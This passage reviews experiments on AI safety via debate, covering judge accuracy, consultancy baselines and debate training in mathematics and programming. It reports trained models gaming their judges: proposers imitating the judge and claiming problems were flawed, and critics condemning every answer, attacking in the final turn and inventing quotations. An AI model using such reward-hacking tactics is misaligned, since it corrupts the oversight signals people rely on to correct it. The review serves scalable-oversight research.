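| How debaters improved | Best-of-N sampling and revision after critiques | DPO training |
| Debaters compared | 20 versions of four models | Checkpoints of one 8B model |
| Rounds | 3 | 2 |
| Model judge in main results | GPT-4-Turbo, not fine-tuned | GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts |
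| Debate accuracy, model judge | 76% | 77% |
| Single consultancy accuracy, model judge | 54% | 68% |
| Human judges | 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy | None |
| Accuracy as debaters improve | Rises | Rises by 4 points |
| Accuracy as consultants improve | Falls | No clear trend |

The NYU study contributes most to understanding how judge accuracy relates to debater skill. Khan et al. found that accuracy rose with skill, but this trend partly reflected differences between the underlying models, and Arnesen et al. considered it ambiguous among debaters at GPT-4's level. Arnesen et al. compared checkpoints of a single model at different stages of training, so differences between models cannot explain the rise in accuracy they found. Their debaters also gained skill through training, which Khan et al. had only approximated with best-of-N sampling.

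The absolute accuracies are not directly comparable. The 77% is an average over weak and strong checkpoints, while the 76% comes from one strong debater, GPT-4-Turbo with the best of 16 arguments. The questions also differ, because Khan and colleagues kept only science-fiction stories and questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous. These figures therefore don't show that a trained 8B model debates as well as GPT-4-Turbo.

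Debate's lead over single consultancy within each study is a better basis for comparison. The lead is 22 points with Khan and colleagues' model judge, 10 with their human judges, and 9 in the NYU study, where the judge was a model trained to imitate human verdicts. Khan and colleagues' model judge readily accepted consultants' claims, which lowered its accuracy in consultancy. The 9- or 10-point figure therefore seems a fairer estimate of how much debate helps on these questions. However, people never judged the NYU study's trained debaters, and its judge might not agree with people about those debates, since it learned from verdicts on other transcripts.

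The two studies had different results as consultants improved, and Arnesen and colleagues pointed to the sycophancy of the judge in Khan et al. as an explanation. Arithmetic partly supports this explanation, because once consultants win more than half the time, any further rise in their win rate lowers the highest accuracy the judge can reach.

But the NYU consultants also never became very persuasive. Their win rate rose from 36% to around 50%, and by this arithmetic accuracy can still be close to 100% at that point. Accuracy might have started to fall if training had continued. The consultants' weakness could be because the fine-tuned judge was harder to fool, or because an 8B model with two iterations of DPO is a much weaker consultant than GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling. One way to tell would be to measure how accurate a judge without fine-tuning is on the same consultants' speeches.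 The team showed the speeches to GPT-4o, but reported the correlation between win rates and not the accuracy of GPT-4o's verdicts.

The debaters' small size also limits the positive result. A GPT-4-class judge may reject most of an 8B model's misleading arguments, in which case training would rarely reward the model for making them. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledged that stronger debaters might find strategies that confuse the judge, such as obfuscated arguments, which are so long and complicated that the honest side can't point out the flaw briefly. The upward trend is therefore little evidence about debaters who reason better than their judge.

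These results are limited evidence about other tasks, because in both studies the debaters could read a story that the judge could not, and Kenton and colleagues found debate most useful on this kind of task.

### The objection to assigned answers

In both studies, the experimenters told each model which answer to defend. Roger (2024) had objected to this design in *Open consultancy* before the NYU study appeared. If people want an answer from a model that knows more than they do, they have no reason to make it argue for a randomly chosen one. Roger proposed letting the model pick its side and training it to make the most convincing case it can. After training, users would take the side it picks as their answer.

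Open consultancy can work even if the model doesn't care about the truth. A model that wants to persuade the judge, and knows how convincing the best case for each answer is, will pick the correct answer whenever the best case for it is more convincing. Single consultancy also requires the judge to know how convincing a case for a correct answer ought to be, because the judge sees only one case. Roger gave a probability of 0.7 that open consultancy, with reinforcement learning, would beat both single consultancy and debate on QuALITY.

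Ensembled consultancy answers much of this objection. It selects whichever answer received the more convincing case, and a model that could perfectly predict the judge's scores would pick the same answer under open consultancy. Debate was still 5 points more accurate than ensembled consultancy. But an open consultant might also do better than ensembled consultancy, because it can work through the question before choosing an answer and estimate which answer is generally easier to defend. Ensembled consultancy relies on two noisy scores from the judge, each for a particular set of speeches.

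The NYU study did not test Roger's prediction because it did not train a model to choose its answer. The closest result is that the SFT debater preferred to defend the correct answer on 66% of questions. Trusting that preference would have been much less accurate than judging debates, but the model had never received a reward for choosing well.

One reply to Roger's post accepted open consultancy as a baseline but argued that it should be compared with open debate, in which the debater also chooses its answer. Another reply questioned whether c_c exceeds c_i at all when a non-expert hears only one side. A model could argue plausibly that √3 is rational or that it is irrational, and such a judge might accept either argument. On this view, the judge finds the truth by comparing the arguments. Double consultancy's 3-point advantage over ensembled consultancy is modest evidence for this, since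 both use the same speeches but only double consultancy lets the judge compare them directly.

Assigning answers at even odds prevents a judge from scoring well by simply trusting the model, and gives experimenters as many cases with a wrong adviser as with a right one. But a real model would usually be right, and this can change which protocol looks best. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them that the model was usually but not always right. Everyone could discuss the questions with the model, and half first read its arguments for both answers, a format similar to double consultancy.

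Reading both sides did not make people more accurate overall, but it did help on the questions the model got wrong. The model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions in this experiment, compared with half in an experiment that assigns its answers. Debate's advantage over single consultancy comes largely from presenting both sides, so it could be considerably smaller with a model that is usually right.

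## Experiments that trained or optimised debaters in 2026

In the NYU study, each debater defended an assigned answer, and the experimenters measured how often the judge picked the correct one. This doesn't show what the debaters would answer if someone simply asked them. Most experiments in 2026 instead had one model, the proposer, write its own answer to an open question. A second model, the critic, assessed or attacked that answer, and the judge decided whether it was correct. In training, the judge's verdict set the reward for both models. The main outcome was proposer accuracy, or how often the proposer's answers were correct, because people would use those answers after training without holding a debate.

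Judge accuracy still matters because it determines how good the reward is. But either model can now learn judge hacking, the proposer by getting the judge to accept wrong answers and the critic by getting it to reject right ones.

### Whether a critic improves the judge's verdicts

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested whether a critic makes the judge's verdicts more accurate. The study did not train any models. Its tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer a rule from example grids. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, and the critic could agree with the proposer. The baseline was open consultancy, which has no critic.

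They measured the judge's verdicts by macro-F1. For proposals that are in fact correct, the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where TP is the number of correct proposals the judge accepts, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts, and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. A second F1 score treats wrong proposals as the class to detect, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. It penalises a judge that always gives the same verdict. If 60.8% of proposals are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 60.8% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.378.

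Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points for three of the five debater-judge pairings and made no significant difference for the other two. With a simpler judge prompt, one of these gains shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3. The improvement came mostly from judges making fewer errors in which they accepted a wrong answer, the more harmful kind of error in training.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about the same experiments, described a case where the critic helped. The problem asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's code ruled out only values of s below n, although the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and accepted the code. The critic pointed out the correct bound and gave a failing case. The judge then traced the code with n = 3 and s = 3, where the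 minimum is 5, and rejected it.

In the three pairings that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage and the judge often just summarised the critic's argument. Of the correct verdicts by one of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, 82% involved checking under consultancy and 31% under debate. In one debate, the critic correctly reported that the code failed for n = 0, but gpt-oss-20B dismissed the objection by citing a special case that was not in the code. Five pairings are too few to establish that the critic's advantage and the judge's checking explain the gains, but developers could measure both before using debate on a new task.

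On 7 June 2026 Elasky and colleagues updated the post with results on mathematics. These are the macro-F1 scores for all eight combinations of task and models:

| Task | Debater and judge | Debate | Open consultancy | Answer without further argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
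| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

In mathematics, debate beat consultancy for all three pairs of models, but for two of those pairs the judge did at least as well when it saw only the proposed answer, as the last column shows. Much of debate's apparent advantage came from consultants persuading the judge to accept wrong answers.

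One reply to the post objected that macro-F1 favours a judge whose verdicts are evenly split, so debate could score better just by making the judge agree less often. Elasky and colleagues responded with plain accuracy figures, which rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points on the three pairings that had gained in May. The reply also argued that a critic that may agree with the proposer is part of a more elaborate grader, not an opponent in a debate. This seems right, so the results are weak evidence of what a critic would do if rewarded for winning.

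Removing the rebuttals left the judges' verdicts unchanged in 94–99% of cases on the pairings that gained in May. This fits the NYU study's finding that a second turn did not help the judge, but neither study trained debaters to rebut a critic of their own answer.

### Training both roles by reinforcement learning

In 2026, Wells and colleagues trained a proposer and a critic, both from the model Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, on the harder questions from a competition mathematics collection. The judge was usually Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. In the shorter version of the debate, the critic replied once to the proposal. The longer version added a reply from the proposer and then a final reply from the critic.

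They compared debate with two other ways of training the same model. The lower reference point, which they called consultancy, trained the proposer alone against the judge. The upper one, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), trained it on the correct answers. With the Llama judge, proposer accuracy rose in every run, and both versions of debate finished between consultancy and RLVR. When the judge was a copy of the debaters' own model, the methods did about equally well, probably because that judge could already classify the answers almost perfectly.

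However, the Llama judge became much less accurate during the longer debates and increasingly rejected correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh language, whether or not it had found a mistake. In some debates it first agreed that the answer looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond.

Proposer accuracy was able to keep rising while this happened because the training algorithm compared each answer's reward with the average for eight attempts at the same question, so only differences in reward mattered. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and later accepts 30% and 5%. If 80% of the answers are correct, the judge's accuracy falls from 84% to 43%. But a correct answer is still 25 percentage points more likely to win than a wrong one, so training still favours correct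 answers. A proposer that hacks the judge does more damage because it also wins with wrong answers, which removes this difference.

The result is preliminary, because the plotted runs used one random seed and the team had put more work into the debate prompts than into the consultancy prompts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) also pointed out that the model had nearly mastered these questions before training. They thought this was why Wells and colleagues had limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, since a model free to reason at length would not have had the same room to improve.

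### Best-of-N as a stand-in for training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on scalable oversight, looked for a cheaper way to test debate designs. It used best-of-N sampling on both roles. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 proposals and 50 critiques of each one, and a weaker model gave the probability that the proposal was correct after reading each critique. If J(a, c) is the judge's score for proposal a after critique c, an ideal proposer and critic would together reach

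$$\max_a \min_c J(a,c)$$

which is the score of the proposal that best survives its strongest critique.

Best-of-N moves part of the way towards this. If a proposal ranks r-th from the bottom among N, and a selector draws n proposals with replacement and keeps the best, it picks that proposal with probability

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With N = 50 and n = 10, the top proposal's chance of being selected rises from 2% to about 18%. The same formula, with the ranking reversed, works for critiques, so the experimenters can vary the optimisation pressure on each role separately without generating new text. But a version with rebuttals needed more than 50,000 model calls per question, costing about $500, and the main analysis covered only 28 questions.

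On programming questions, selecting proposals by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic countered this on programming and on formal proofs. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and on grid puzzles but lowered it on proofs, where giving the proposer more tokens to think with worked better than debate.

Selecting the most damaging critiques brought no clear further gain over taking whatever the critic wrote. If the same were true of training, developers could train only the proposer, and much of the case for self-play would disappear. But the result is inconclusive. The estimates became noisier as selection on the critic increased, so a small benefit would have gone unnoticed. On some tasks, the proposer was already close to the highest possible accuracy, which left the critic little to improve. Private reasoning was also left out to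 save money, so critics often listed several false flaws before they found a real one, and by then the judge had good reason to distrust them.

More questions would also not remove the difference between selection and learning. Best-of-N works on one question at a time, whereas reinforcement learning can teach a model a habit that works on every question, such as better error checking or the blanket condemnation that Wells and colleagues saw.

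### Google DeepMind's training runs

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a paper on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's judgment replaces human ratings as the reward. Kenton also led the 2024 comparison of debate with other protocols there. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below this but soon overtook it.

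The same model played both proposer and critic, with different prompts and private reasoning in each role. The judge read the solution and the critique and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The proposer's reward was r, the fraction of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r. The reward did not use the correct answers. In the baseline, the proposer trained against the judge without a critic.

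The baseline shows the failures that debate is meant to prevent. The proposer learned to write comments that imitated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. It also used an authoritative tone and sometimes declared the problem itself flawed. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell.

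With a critic, the highest accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered this share of the difference between the baseline and training on correct answers:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%$$

The team estimated a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher than the baseline's. The 45% figure is much less certain, because each of the three peaks has a margin of error of about a point or more, and the highest and lowest are less than five points apart.

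The more useful result is that accuracy with debate levelled off near its peak. With the baseline, developers would have to stop training at the right moment. On tasks without known answers they would have no way to identify that moment, so they could easily end up with a model well below its best. With debate, they could train for longer and still have a model near its peak.

The judge's behaviour helps to explain this. Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient between its verdicts and the truth,

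$$\frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

where TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. The value is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It fell steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer with debate. However, the team also trained debaters at a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. Some of the delay before the judge deteriorates could simply be a result of slower training.

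A rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge, but it helped when the team weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. With the weakened judge, accuracy held up best when the proposer could answer the critique, less well with a critique alone, and worst without a critic. This may be why rebuttals looked worthless in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, though those also involved no training.

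In preliminary runs with untrained critics, debate did no better than the baseline. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer, but Arcadia Alignment's results suggest the opposite. Neither conclusion has strong evidence yet. It seems plausible that an untrained critic is good enough against a proposer that has gone through only mild selection, but fails once the proposer has had many training steps to learn to get past it.

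### Limits on the critic

Debate worked in these runs only because the team limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words and penalised it for going over. Without a limit, the critic wrote increasingly long messages and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper.

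This suggests another explanation for the difference between the two reinforcement learning studies. Kenton and colleagues attributed Wells and colleagues' results largely to easier questions and the limit on the model's reasoning. But Kenton and colleagues' own critics also hacked the judge when they could write at length, so the tighter word limit may matter just as much. That limit, 150 words, may also be too short for a critic to explain a subtle mistake.

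Even with the limit, the critics were not very honest. They learned to point out missing steps and unjustified claims, but they also quibbled over the wording of problems, wrote in capitals and insisted that the proposer had made a catastrophic error. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the critic rarely did so by the end of training because it earned reward only for rejections. With the weakened judge, critics invented quotations from the solution.

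Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this in principle. They plan to keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so a critic may lie as long as its attacks make that answer more accurate. This requires less than the 2018 proposal, which relied on lies being harder to defend than to refute. The requirement is met if the critic's false objections weaken right and wrong answers about equally. False objections would do harm if they were more effective against right answers, or if they drowned out the real objections.

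The judge may be a bigger obstacle than the critic. In a further experiment, the team used the correct answers to train a critic. The critic learned to recognise whether a solution was right, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge.

### How these designs differ from the NYU study

| Study | Task | Roles | How debaters improved | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
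| Arnesen and colleagues | Two-option questions about a story hidden from the judge | Two debaters with assigned answers | Modified DPO | Judge accuracy |
| Elasky and colleagues | Programming, logic puzzles, mathematics | Proposer, and a critic that may agree | No training or selection | Macro-F1 of the judge's verdicts |
| Wells and colleagues | Competition mathematics | Proposer and critic | Reinforcement learning | Proposer accuracy |
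| Arcadia Alignment | Programming, grid puzzles, formal proofs | Proposer and critic | Best-of-N | Proposer accuracy |
| Kenton and colleagues | Competition mathematics | Proposer and critic | Reinforcement learning | Proposer accuracy |

The 4-point gain at NYU was in the judge's accuracy, whereas the 2-point gain at Google DeepMind came from the proposer improving while the judge at best held steady. NYU's debaters could help the judge by quoting more of a story it had not seen. In mathematics the judge has the whole problem, so a critic can help only by finding errors or drawing attention to them. Mathematics is therefore a more direct test of refutation, which the NYU study found little sign of.

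Reinforcement learning also tests the judge harder than the NYU team's DPO, because DeepMind's debaters continually received new verdicts. But competition problems have definite answers, and the judge only has to decide whether the final answer is right. Debate may work less well for research plans or value judgments, where it is harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

### Using models in place of human judges

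All of the 2026 experiments above used language models as judges. Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that training will need model judges because one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, more than people can read. They expect each generation of models to judge the next. How well this substitutes for human judgment depends partly on whether debate helps models and people in the same way.

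*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested human and AI judges on claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with assigned positions and no debate training. Each judge chose between two statements before and after reading a debate. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = 0.028) but did not improve after single consultancy. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant (p = 0.068).

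These results show that a debate can make a knowledgeable model judge less accurate, so developers need to test each judge before training against it. They don't show that people are better judges. Both models were far more accurate than people after the debate, and they had less room to improve because they already knew most of the answers. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), a study of 369 people, found that manipulative rhetoric moved human judges' verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used it.
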